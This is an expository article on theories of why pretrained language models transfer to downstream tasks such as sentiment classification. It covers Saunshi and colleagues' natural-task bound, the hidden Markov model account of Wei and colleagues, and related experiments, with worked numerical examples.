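# Why Pretrained Language Models Help with Other Tasks: The Main Theoretical Accounts

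## What pretraining does and what needs explaining

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given the text around them. Its developers first pretrain it, which means setting its parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, from about a hundred million to hundreds of billions of them) by training it to predict words in a large corpus. The correct words are already in the corpus, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The pretrained network is then a good starting point for quite different tasks, which researchers call downstream tasks, such as sorting news by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or telling a favourable film review from an unfavourable one.

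In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, an early demonstration, Howard and Ruder (2018) pretrained a network on 103 million words of Wikipedia and then adapted it with 100 labelled film reviews from IMDb. It did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000 labelled reviews. When they also trained it to predict words in 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones. Pretraining followed by adaptation soon became the normal way to build a text classifier, but why it works so well is much less settled.

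### Predicting words

Pretraining has two common forms. In next-word prediction, the network reads from left to right and at every point outputs the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example of "The food was", after which a model might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". In masked-word prediction, some words in a text are hidden, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a corpus of 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia and trained their network to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words).

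A network might be pretrained on the review "The plot creaks, but the two leads are a joy." In next-word training it has to predict "joy" from the words before it, while in masked training it may have to restore "creaks" from the rest of the review. Neither method labels the review as favourable, but a network that has kept track of the "but" will do better at choosing "joy" over "bore".

The usual score for a prediction is cross-entropy. If the model gave probability q to the word that actually occurred, the loss is −log q, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as q shrinks. Suppose three words can follow some context, with true probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the model gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the average loss is ½·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 1.75 bits. A model with exactly the true probabilities would still lose 1.5 bits on average, because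 the next word really is uncertain. That unavoidable 1.5 is the entropy of the true distribution. The remaining 0.25 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's distribution q from the true distribution p. In general, summing over all words w in the vocabulary,

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)].

On the right, the first term is the entropy, which training cannot change, and the second is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Minimising cross-entropy therefore only pushes the model towards the true word probabilities. The average of the KL term over all contexts in the corpus is the excess loss ε, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest achievable loss. (Some theorems instead measure ε from the loss of the best model of a given size.) Nobody knows the exact entropy of real text, so ε cannot be calculated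 from a training run. Theorems typically assume that ε is small and try to derive a result about another task, such as classifying film reviews.

Inside the network the probabilities come from a much shorter list of numbers. The network turns a context s into a vector f(s), its features. It also holds one vector φ(w) for every word, and it scores each word by the inner product f(s)·φ(w), called a logit. The final layer, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

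q(w | s) = exp(f(s)·φ(w)) / Σ exp(f(s)·φ(w′)), with the sum over all words w′.

The smaller BERT model has features of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It predicts the next or missing word using only those 768 numbers, which are also what people most often reuse for other tasks.

### Putting the model to other uses

A pretrained language model can classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable without using any labelled examples. One way is to add "It was ___" to each review and check whether the model gives "great" or "terrible" the higher probability of filling the blank. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this with RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with 125 million parameters. It classified 79.0% of sentences correctly in SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews on which guessing gets about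 half right.

Several methods use labels to go further, and they differ in how much of the pretrained model they change. Head tuning freezes the model and trains only a small classifier, the head, on its outputs, which may be the features or the word probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier with a few hundred parameters on the frozen features of a small GPT-2 model and got 87.5% on a version of the same film-review data. They got 91.4% when they trained the whole network, which has about 100 million parameters.

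Prompt tuning also freezes the model, but trains a few input vectors placed before the text. These act like extra words but need not match any word in the vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) points out that five such vectors for a model of 11 billion parameters contain 20,480 numbers. With somewhat longer prompts, prompt tuning matched ordinary fine-tuning at that size on a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but it did worse than fine-tuning on smaller models. The model in that paper writes out the label as text, whereas the usual version in theoretical work trains a small classifier along with the prompt.

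In full fine-tuning, the film site would add a new classification layer on top of the network and continue training all the parameters on its labelled reviews. Devlin and colleagues did this with BERT for three passes over each classification dataset, and needed at most an hour on one specialised chip.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a middle option between freezing the pretrained model and fine-tuning all of it. The method freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so the correction has low rank. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable parameters instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. On SST-2, with the full training set of about 67,000 sentences, Hu and colleagues scored 95.1% by training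 0.3 million parameters, compared with 94.8% for fine-tuning all 125 million.

### The puzzle

On the face of it, the film site's project should fail, because a network with 125 million adjustable parameters can fit a few hundred labels in an enormous number of ways, most of which amount to memorising the reviews. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) illustrates the danger with a toy calculation. With fewer examples than parameters, a plain linear regression fits the noise in its data and ends up further from the right answer than a random guess. Howard and Ruder report a similar problem in an early attempt at fine-tuning, where a predecessor's language model overfitted with 10,000 labelled examples. They credit their own success partly to gentler training, such as unfreezing the network one layer at a time.

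Later models can be fine-tuned with less care. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-base on small random samples of SST-2, either with a new classifier layer on top or with the fill-in-the-blank prompt. The accuracies are percentages averaged over five samples.

| Labelled sentences per class | New classifier layer | Fill-in-the-blank prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 79.0 |
| 16 | 79.7 | 89.0 |
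| 64 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| 512 | 91.4 | 92.0 |

The prompted model reaches 89% accuracy after training on 32 labelled sentences. Choosing the training settings took another 32, so the full count is 64. The two columns also show that the labels partly serve to teach the model which output means praise and which means complaint. With a new classifier layer, training on the first 32 sentences gives roughly the accuracy that the prompted model has before it sees any, as if the network could already tell praise from complaint.

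A few labels are not enough for every task, though. On RTE, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, the same model with a prompt starts at 53.1%, close to guessing, and reaches only 68.9% with 64 examples per class. An explanation of why pretraining helps should therefore also allow for tasks where it helps much less.

More recent models can do some tasks well without task-specific training, but why pretraining helps still needs explaining. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT model asked for the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, with no examples, is right 91% of the time and a Gemini model 85%, and that adding a few examples to the prompt raises these to 93% and 91% without changing any weights. Such models have usually been trained further on instructions and human feedback, so their scores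 do not isolate what word prediction contributed. Labeled data also remains useful for some tasks. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found that GPT-4 without examples was better at sentiment than a simple classifier trained on the full data, but clearly worse on three other kinds of task, especially those with many categories.

Ordinary learning theory does not explain any of this. Its standard guarantees assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution and that the task is the same in both. Wu, Lee and Ge, in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, stress that pretraining fits this assumption badly, since people may train on web pages with a word-prediction loss and then measure accuracy at classifying news articles. No standard theorem connects a low loss on the first task to accuracy on the second.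 The adaptation stage does fit the theory, since the film site's labelled reviews and its future ones come from the same source, but the classical guarantees are too weak there. A typical one bounds the gap between training error and true error by roughly the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples. For 125 million parameters and 1,000 reviews, that bound is about 350, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

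### Three questions, three accounts

It helps to split the puzzle into three questions, because a good answer to one can leave the others untouched.

A review contains the information needed to judge its sentiment, but a pretrained model compresses the review, and a compression tuned to word prediction might discard that information. Cross-entropy is an average over all contexts, so a model could in principle do well on grammar and topic and still get a good score, even if it did poorly on the occasional word that depends on the writer's opinion.

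A simple method may be unable to read out the information that features contain. If the features were scrambled with an intricate but reversible code, all the information would survive, but a linear classifier could not use it. Experimental evidence suggests that form matters in this way. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on synthetic statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the random seed. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, yet after identical fine-tuning on a new task, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park attribute the difference to how each network had arranged the cities internally. The setting is very artificial, but the experiment shows that networks with nearly equal pretraining loss can differ widely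 in how useful they are for a new task.

A theory must also explain why a few labelled examples suffice, even in head tuning. With 768 features, some linear classifier can perfectly fit any labelling of 32 reviews in general position, even a random one. So even if a good classifier exists, fitting the 32 reviews does not guarantee finding it. A related question is why a few passes over the data are enough. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) addresses this question and describes the theory of fine-tuning as still limited.

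The first of the three main accounts comes from Saunshi and colleagues. They propose that many classification tasks can be recast as sentence completion, so that a bounded linear function of the true next-word probabilities solves them. They call such tasks natural. If a language model has low excess loss, some linear classifier on the model's own probabilities is guaranteed to do nearly as well. This addresses the first two questions but not the third, because the guarantee covers the best possible classifier and not the number of labels needed to find it.

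Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, suppose that unseen variables generate the text, in the simplest case through a hidden Markov model, and that the downstream label depends on those variables. Accurate word predictions then carry information about the variables. For particular models of text, they prove that a linear function of word probabilities gives the label, which Saunshi and colleagues assume. Their theorems, too, show that a good head or prompt exists. The paper leaves out full fine-tuning because analysing it would mean describing the network's weights, and the paper treats the network as a black box.

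The third account tries to explain directly why a few labels can be enough. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argue that adapting a pretrained model takes very few degrees of freedom, and they call this number the intrinsic dimension. By training only about 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across the weights of a large RoBERTa model, they reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score on paraphrase recognition. If the labels only have to determine 200 numbers, a few thousand examples could plausibly be enough. However, the account includes no theory of text, so it does not explain how the model came to represent sentiment or paraphrase. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of such tasks falls during pretraining, even though the model is not trained on them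 then, and they left the reason to future work.

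## The sentence-completion account

Suppose the film site has a next-word model but no labelled reviews. Some people end their online reviews with ":)" or ":(", so the site can give the model a whole review, compare the probabilities of the two emoticons as the next word, and call the review favourable if ":)" is more likely. Saunshi and colleagues start from this comparison. A model with the right probabilities for the two emoticons after every review can classify sentiment without further training.

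Most reviews do not end in an emoticon, so both probabilities are tiny, and a model could estimate them badly with almost no effect on its cross-entropy. Adding a prompt such as "This movie is" helps, as "It was ___" did for RoBERTa, because the next word is then quite likely to be an adjective that depends on what the reviewer thought. The site can also compare more words, by adding up the probabilities of favourable adjectives such as "great" and "charming" and subtracting those of unfavourable ones.

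The result is a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, in which favourable adjectives have weight +1, unfavourable ones have −1 and every other word has 0. The weights can also be less extreme. For example, "long" is probably a mild complaint and might get −0.3, and the site could use a few labelled reviews to choose the weight. In general, the site has a linear classifier whose inputs are the next-word probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary.

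### Natural tasks

Write p\*(w | s) for the true probability that word w follows text s. "True" refers to whatever process produced the corpus, not to any model's estimate. A linear classifier has a weight v(w) for each word and gives the text s the score

v·p\*(s) = Σ v(w) p\*(w | s), with the sum over all words w.

A positive score means "favourable" and a negative one "unfavourable". The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), measures how well the scores match the labels, where y is +1 for a favourable label and −1 for an unfavourable one. The loss is zero only when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, and it is at least 1 whenever the sign is wrong, so the average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate.

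Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some classifier v, with every weight between −B and B, has an average loss of at most τ on the true probabilities. (With more than two classes, each class has its own weights.) The definition depends on the task, the prompt and the language of the corpus, but not on any model.

The number τ is the loss that would remain even if the site had the exact next-word probabilities. Part of it comes from reviews so ambivalent that their own writers might label them either way. The rest comes from a limitation of the method, since a label may depend on the text in a way that doesn't affect the next word. For example, whether a review contains an even number of letters is well defined but unrelated to the next word, so the best available τ is about 1, the loss of a classifier that scores everything zero.

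B measures how much the classifier has to amplify differences in probability. If the two indicative words always differ in probability by 0.008, in the right direction, then a margin of 1 requires weights of +125 and −125. Without a limit on B, nearly every dataset of a few thousand reviews would count as natural. Just as 768 features are enough to fit any labelling of 32 reviews, the 50,000 or so probabilities that GPT-2 outputs are almost certainly enough, with unlimited weights, to fit any labelling of a few thousand. The classifier would do this by amplifying tiny differences in the probabilities of irrelevant words.

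### From low loss to good classification

A real site does not have p\*, only a model's probabilities q(w | s), with excess loss ε on the corpus. Theorem 4.1 in the paper states that, for a (τ, B)-natural task, the best linear classifier on q has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

γ is the largest number, up to 1, for which every context s is at least γ times as probable in the corpus as in the task. If some fraction of the corpus's contexts were drawn from the same distribution as the site's reviews, γ would be at least that fraction.

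The proof is short. Take the classifier v that makes the task natural and apply it, unchanged, to the model's probabilities. The hinge loss never changes by more than the score does (mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz), so switching from p\* to q adds at most the average size of the change in score, |v·(q − p\*)|. By Jensen's inequality, an average of sizes is at most the square root of the average square:

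extra loss ≤ √( average over the task of (v·(q − p\*))² ).

That average is over the film site's reviews, whereas ε is an average over the corpus. Here γ comes in. No review is more than 1/γ times as probable in the task as in the corpus, and a square is never negative, so

average over the task ≤ (1/γ) · average over the corpus.

The last step relates the change in score to cross-entropy. Since no weight exceeds B in size, |v·(q − p\*)| is at most B times the sum of |q(w) − p\*(w)| over all words. Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of that sum by twice the KL divergence of q from p\*, measured in nats. In the earlier three-word example, the KL divergence is 0.25 bits, or 0.173 nats, so the sum can be at most √(2 × 0.173) ≈ 0.59, which is close to the actual sum of 0.5. The average KL divergence over the corpus is exactly ε, so the average squared change in score is at most 2B²ε/γ, and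 the extra loss is at most the square root of that.

The argument takes the worst case at every step, so the bound holds even if all of the model's excess loss falls on exactly the words that the classifier reads in texts like the site's reviews, with every error pointing the wrong way. A model that spreads its errors over "of" and "which" in legal documents would do far better than the bound, but the two models can have the same ε.

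### What the bound amounts to in numbers

In the earlier example, the two indicative words differ in probability by 0.008, so B is 125, and τ is 0 if the difference always has the right sign. If γ is 0.001, the bound is √(2 × 125² × ε / 0.001), which falls below 0.1 only if ε is under about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per word. If a good prompt raises the difference to 0.4, the weights need only be 2.5, and ε need only be under 8 × 10⁻⁷. The prompt allows ε to be 2,500 times larger, which helps explain why prompts matter, but no language model comes close to either figure.

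More favorable constants would not make the bound useful either. Probabilities sum to 1, so a score can never exceed B, and a margin of 1 needs B to be at least 1. The most favorable case is B = 1 and γ = 1, where the reviewer's next word always reveals the opinion and the corpus consists entirely of reviews like the site's. Even then, the bound falls below 0.1 only when ε is below 0.005. On standard test texts, the smallest GPT-2 model's loss is some tenths of a nat per word higher than the largest's, so its excess loss is at least that big, yet it still classifies film reviews well.

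Realistic values of γ are also small. If one in every hundred words of a corpus belonged to film reviews, and each review were a hundred words long, only one context in ten thousand would be the end of a review, so γ could be no larger than about 0.0001. Adding a prompt has opposing effects. "This movie is" lowers B by concentrating the probability on useful words, but it also lowers γ, because a complete review followed by those three words is rarer in ordinary text than a complete review alone. A prompt that no one would write could bring γ close to zero.

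The theorem thus explains the direction of the effect but not its size. Lower loss on word prediction lowers the upper bound on classification loss for every natural task, without anyone having chosen the tasks in advance. This direction matches experience, as *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) notes that pretraining loss generally correlates strongly with downstream performance, which is why developers use it to compare models. The correlation has exceptions, and theorists have built low-loss models whose features are poor. The size of the effect is harder to explain, because ε alone does not show why a model with an excess loss of 0.1 or more classifies nine out of ten reviews correctly.

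Later theory has the same difficulty. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) proved that the distance between two words' vectors φ(w) in a model tracks how different the words' contexts are, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but only up to an error of √(ε/p), where p is the frequency of the rarer word. For a word that makes up one ten-thousandth of the text, this error falls below 0.1 only if ε is under one in a million. Indicative words such as ":)" are mostly rare, so an average loss over all words constrains their vectors very little.

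### Why a softmax model recovers only part of the probabilities

Theorem 4.1 assumes the model can output any list of probabilities. A real language model computes its probabilities from its features, and the smallest GPT-2 has only 768 of these, too few to produce every possible distribution over 50,000 tokens. Even when perfectly trained, such a model will usually get many individual probabilities wrong. A short calculation shows what it does get right.

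Fix the word vectors φ(w) and let training choose the best features f(s) for one context. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to f(s) is

Σ q(w | s) φ(w) − Σ p\*(w | s) φ(w),

and at the optimum it is zero. So the average word vector under the model's probabilities equals the average word vector under the true ones. That gives 768 equations, and hence 768 facts about the true distribution that the model has exactly right.

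For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and a single feature. "Great" has the vector 1, "terrible" has −1 and "the" has 0. The true probabilities after some review are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The model's best fit is 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32, none of which is close. However, the difference between the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" is 0.2 in both cases, so a classifier that subtracts one from the other gets exactly the right score. A classifier that relied on the probability of "the" would be far off, because the model gives it 0.32 instead of 0.6.

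Saunshi and colleagues therefore restrict the classifiers. They call a task natural with respect to the word vectors if a good v exists among the weights of the form v(w) = λ·φ(w), where λ is a vector of 768 numbers. The score then becomes λ·Σ q(w | s) φ(w). They call the sum, which is the average word vector under the model's predictions, the conditional mean features. After a favourable review and the prompt "This movie is", these features lie among the vectors for "great" and its neighbours.

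Theorem 4.2 gives the same bound as before, τ + √(2B²ε/γ), for a linear classifier on the conditional mean features, but ε is now the gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss that any features could reach with the same word vectors. This ε is smaller than the old one because it no longer includes the error from distributions that a model with 768 features cannot produce. But the condition on the task is stricter, since the useful contrasts between words must already be present in the word vectors. The proof also uses the fact that, for classifiers of the permitted form, the best softmax model gives exactly the same scores as the true probabilities, as in the miniature example. The best softmax model can therefore replace p\* in the argument, and its KL divergence from the trained model averages exactly ε.

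The paper also refines γ, which compares how probable each context is on the task and in the corpus. The refined coefficient compares the model's squared errors in the conditional mean features on the task with those on the corpus, in every direction of the 768-dimensional space. Texts that never occur in the corpus then no longer make the bound useless, provided that the model's errors on them resemble its errors elsewhere. The refined coefficient is never smaller than γ, but nobody can calculate it for real text, because the errors are relative to the true probabilities, which are unknown.

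### From conditional mean features to ordinary ones

Hardly anyone uses conditional mean features. People who do head tuning take the ordinary features f(s), and the theorem does not cover those unless the two are related. To connect them, Saunshi and colleagues make an assumption about the denominator of the softmax, Z = Σ exp(f·φ(w)), considered as a function of the feature vector f. They assume that its logarithm is quadratic:

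log Z(f) = ½ f·Af + b·f + c,

for some matrix A, vector b and constant c. The gradient of log Z(f) is always the conditional mean feature vector (this is a standard property of the softmax). The gradient of the quadratic is Af + b. If the assumption holds, the conditional mean features are simply a linear function of the ordinary ones, and any linear classifier on the former is also a linear classifier on the latter. The guarantee carries over.

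If the word vectors were scattered like draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean b and covariance A, a sum over a very large vocabulary would be close to the quadratic form, but real word vectors are not Gaussian. When Saunshi and colleagues fitted a linear function from GPT-2's features to its conditional mean features, the residuals in their three checks were 0.18, 0.28 and 0.39, where 0 would be an exact fit. The relation is therefore roughly linear at best, and applying the theorem to the features people actually use is an approximation.

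### The experiments with GPT-2

The paper's experiments date from 2020 and use a small GPT-2 model, so their accuracies are far below those of current models, but they are useful as a test of the mechanism. Saunshi and colleagues froze the model and trained linear classifiers on several summaries of what it computes after reading a text. One task was the sentence version of SST, with about 6,900 labelled training sentences from film reviews. Another was AG News, which involves sorting news items into four topics. The table gives the percentage of test items classified correctly.

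| Input to the classifier | SST (2 classes) | AG News (4 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| Conditional mean features (768 numbers) | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Probabilities of at most 30 chosen words | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, for comparison | 91.4 | 94.5 |

The row for 30 words most directly supports the sentence-completion idea. The researchers chose words obviously related to the task, discarded the model's other 50,000 or so probabilities, and lost less than a point compared with the conditional mean features. A random projection of all the probabilities down to 768 numbers did much worse than the 30 words, so the classifier's performance depends on which features it gets. The model's next-word probabilities reflect sentiment and topic even without a prompt.

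The ordinary features outperform the conditional mean features by 4.2 points on SST and 6.1 on AG News, and the paper does not explain this gap. The quadratic assumption implies only that the ordinary features are at least as good. If the linear relation held exactly and could be inverted, the best classifiers on the two sets would perform equally well. Most of the practical success therefore comes from features that the theorem covers only approximately, and part of it comes from whatever the approximation misses.

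The softmax formula suggests where some of the difference comes from. The logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities is f(s)·(φ(w) − φ(w′)), which is linear in the ordinary features, while the difference between the probabilities is not. Suppose ":)" has probability 0.0004 after one review and ":(" has 0.0001. The difference is 0.0003, which a classifier on probabilities would have to multiply by more than 3,000 to get a margin of 1. The ratio is 4, and a linear classifier on the features can compute its logarithm directly. A head on the ordinary features can thus use evidence from rare words that a head on probabilities has trouble amplifying. This advantage is hard to capture in the theorem, because Pinsker's inequality bounds differences and a low average loss guarantees little about the ratios of very small probabilities.

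The effect of prompts is consistent with this account. When Saunshi and colleagues added a task-specific prompt before extracting the features, the conditional mean features improved more than the ordinary ones, which narrowed the gap between them. A prompt such as "This movie is" shifts the evidence from rare words to common ones, where differences and ratios carry much the same information.

Full fine-tuning is ahead of every frozen variant in the table, and the theorems do not apply to it at all. They concern a fixed list of probabilities or features. (Malladi and colleagues later carried the notion of a natural task over to the fine-tuning of very wide networks.)

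### An objective designed for classification

If the quadratic form of log Z is what makes ordinary features useful to a linear classifier, one could build it in. Saunshi and colleagues tried this with an objective they call Quad. Ordinary cross-entropy for a context s followed by the word w is −f(s)·φ(w) + log Z. Quad replaces the second term:

−f(s)·φ(w) + ½ Σ (f(s)·φ(w′))², with the sum over all words w′.

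Averaged over the true next word, this loss equals half the squared distance between the list of logits f(s)·φ(w′) and the list of true probabilities, plus a constant. The logits therefore estimate the probabilities directly, without exponentials. A linear classifier on the estimated probabilities is then also a linear classifier on the features, so the assumption about Z is unnecessary.

Quad performed well on some classification tasks, so the properties that the proof requires of word prediction are evidently enough by themselves to produce usable features, at least for some tasks. Its interest is theoretical, because it cannot replace cross-entropy for language modelling in general. Its logits can be negative, so they are not probabilities, and squared error barely distinguishes a word with probability 0.0001 from one with 0.000001, a difference that matters for generating text.

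### How many labels the classifier needs

Neither theorem gives an upper limit on the number of labelled reviews needed to find the good classifier. The definition of a natural task does not give one either. The vector v has one weight per word, and when B is 125, the bound on the size of the weights is far too loose to show that 32 examples are enough.

For linear classifiers on frozen features, Wang splits the excess classification loss into a representation error, which the classifier inherits from pretraining, and an estimation error, which comes from having only a finite number of labels. Saunshi and colleagues' bound covers the representation error, and Wang adds the estimation error. Wang's compatibility conditions amount to assuming that linear scores on the features can approximate the evidence for each class, so the result still needs something like naturalness.

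Wang also points out that a model's loss doesn't fully determine its features. Multiplying every feature vector by an invertible matrix M, and every word vector by the inverse of M's transpose, leaves every logit f(s)·φ(w), and therefore every probability, unchanged. This doesn't affect whether a good linear classifier exists, because the classifier can undo M, but it can affect how many labels the site needs. If M shrinks the direction that separates praise from complaint to a thousandth of its length, a classifier with the usual penalty on large weights will need many more reviews to pick out that direction. Two models with the same probabilities, and so identical guarantees under Theorem 4.1, could perform quite differently after 32 labelled reviews.

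### Whether indicative words are what pretraining learns from

The sentence-completion account can also be read as a description of training, not just of the finished model. On this reading, the model learned about sentiment indirectly, by predicting the verb in sentences such as "I loved this movie" and "I hated this movie" in its training text. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang and Hashimoto, 2021) tested this idea on masked-word models. In "I like this movie", hiding "like" teaches the model about sentiment, while hiding "this" does not. BERT's training hides words at random, so most of its training examples seem unhelpful for learning sentiment.

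In a small-scale experiment, they took half the SST-2 training sentences, wrote the correct label, "positive" or "negative", at the end of each, and pretrained small networks on them from scratch. In the ideal case, the hidden word was always the label, which made pretraining the same as supervised sentiment classification. In other versions, they hid a random word of the review instead in 20%, 40% or more of the cases. They then fine-tuned each network on the other half of the data, without labels in the text. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of random words rose. At 20% the network was already worse than in the ideal case, at 80% it barely beat a network with no pretraining, and at 100% it did worse than no pretraining.

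If that account were complete, BERT should not work. The researchers therefore tested BERT itself, but lacked the resources to retrain it, so they continued its pretraining on text from three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, classifying news by topic, and detecting extremely partisan news articles. They used lists of sentiment, emotion and topic words to identify indicative words. One version of BERT was trained to predict only these words, another to predict any words except these, and a third to predict random words as usual. They then fine-tuned each version with 20 labelled examples for the first two tasks and 515 for the third.

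Extra training on predicting indicative words gave the best results, as the sentence-completion account would predict. But the version whose extra training excluded those words still improved on the original BERT, and the results of ordinary random masking were much closer to that version's than to those of the version trained only on indicative words. Zhang and Hashimoto conclude that most of the gain comes from generic words. One objection is that all three versions started from a BERT already trained on billions of words, including indicative ones, so the experiment measures the effect of extra training and cannot show what a model would learn if it had never been trained to predict a sentiment word. The lists of indicative words are also rough, and some of the "generic" words may have carried sentiment.

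The result weakens the idea that pretraining helps with a downstream task mainly because the corpus contained disguised examples of that task. A model may need to predict words like "this" and "which" well in order to represent sentences well enough to judge a review. The result is consistent with Theorem 4.1, which relates a model's final loss to its usefulness regardless of which words contributed to the loss.

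Zhang and Hashimoto's own explanation is that predicting any word from the others teaches the model which words depend on which. To check this, they measured how strongly BERT's predictions for one word depend on another and linked the words in each sentence accordingly. The links matched 58.7% of those in grammarians' parse trees, against 54.1% for joining neighbouring words and 55.9% for a classic method of learning grammar without labels. They also analysed a simplified model of text in which a hidden variable, such as the topic, influences every word, and there are a few direct connections between words. In this model, predicting one word from the rest is nearly equivalent to estimating the hidden variable and then predicting the word from it, and the approximation is better when the direct connections are weaker. Every word in the text, indicative or not, helps to estimate the hidden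 variable.

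## The hidden-variable account

Saunshi and colleagues define natural tasks but give no general reason why sentiment or topic classification should be among them. Zhang and Hashimoto suggest a reason using a simplified model of text. If an unseen topic influences every word, and the label depends on the topic, then accurate word predictions must contain evidence about the label. Wei and colleagues prove theorems based on this idea that hold when the hidden variables meet certain conditions.

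### Text from a hidden Markov model

Their simplest model of how text arises is the hidden Markov model (HMM). A text passes through a sequence of hidden states H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, one for each word, from a finite set. Each state emits a word at random, and the next state then follows at random. Apart from the starting state, two tables of probabilities govern the whole process, and they stay the same throughout the text:

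A(h′, h) = the probability that the next state is h′ if the present one is h,

W(w, h) = the probability that state h emits the word w.

A is the transition matrix and W is the emission matrix. W has one column for each state, which gives that state's distribution over the vocabulary. The word at each position depends only on the current state, and that state depends only on the previous one.

Suppose a language has three words, "lovely", "film" and "dull", and two hidden states, praise and complaint. Praise produces the words with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and complaint with (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Each word after the first has the same state as the previous word with probability 0.92. A masked-word model is given "___ lovely". If the state at the blank is praise, the next word is "lovely" with probability 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.56. If it is complaint, the probability is 0.08 × 0.6 +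 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.14. If both states were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives praise a probability of 0.56/0.70 = 0.8 and complaint 0.2. The vector (0.8, 0.2) is called the posterior and contains the probabilities of the hidden states given the observed words.

Wei and colleagues define the label using a linear function of this posterior. They write π for the posterior over the state just before the review's first word, and call the review favourable if μ·π ≥ 0, where μ is a fixed vector with one weight per state. With μ = (1, −1), a review is favourable if praise is at least as probable as complaint. The label is therefore what an ideal reader who knew A and W would conclude from the words, which may differ from the text's actual state.

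### Why a linear classifier is enough

Put a blank in front of the review, as in the example, and let p\* be the vector of true probabilities for the missing word. The probability of a word w is a sum over the states that could have emitted it:

p\*(w) = Σ W(w, h) π(h), with the sum over all states h.

The rest of the review affects the missing word only through the state, so only π depends on those other words. In matrix form, p\* = Wπ.

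Suppose the columns of W are linearly independent, meaning that no state's word distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Then W has a left inverse, a matrix W⁺ with W⁺W equal to the identity, and W⁺p\* = π. The word probabilities determine the posterior, and

μ·π = μ·(W⁺p\*) = v·p\*, where v = (W⁺)ᵀμ.

Theorem 3.3, the head-tuning theorem, proves that a linear classifier with weights v on the word probabilities reproduces the label exactly, which Saunshi and colleagues assume.

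In the example, the posterior (0.8, 0.2) gives the missing word the probabilities 0.8 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). To recover the posterior from these probabilities, let a be the unknown probability of praise. Then "lovely" has probability 0.6a + 0.1(1 − a), and setting this equal to 0.5 gives a = 0.8. For μ = (1, −1), the classifier's weights on the three words are 2, 0 and −2. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which equals μ applied to the posterior, 0.8 − 0.2. The film site does not need to know A or W, since it can learn the three weights from labelled reviews.

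The full proof also covers the case where the chain of states has not settled into its long-run distribution. Placing a blank before the review shifts every word along by one position, so in this case the state at the blank can have different prior probabilities from the state that defines the label. Each posterior is a prior multiplied by the probability of the review given the state, then rescaled to add up to 1. The probability of the review given the state is the same for both, because A and W do not change along the text. The two posteriors therefore differ only by a fixed positive factor for each state and an overall rescaling. The classifier can build the factors into μ, and rescaling by a positive number cannot change the sign of the score.

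### Non-degeneracy

Wei and colleagues call the independence of W's columns non-degeneracy. The example loses this property if we add a third state, for reviewers with mixed opinions, that emits the words with probabilities (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), the average of the other two distributions. If the model gives the missing word these probabilities, the posterior could be (0, 0, 1), meaning the reviewer certainly has a mixed opinion, or (0.5, 0.5, 0), meaning the reviewer certainly has a firm opinion but is equally likely to hold either one. No classifier on the word probabilities, linear or otherwise, can distinguish these cases.

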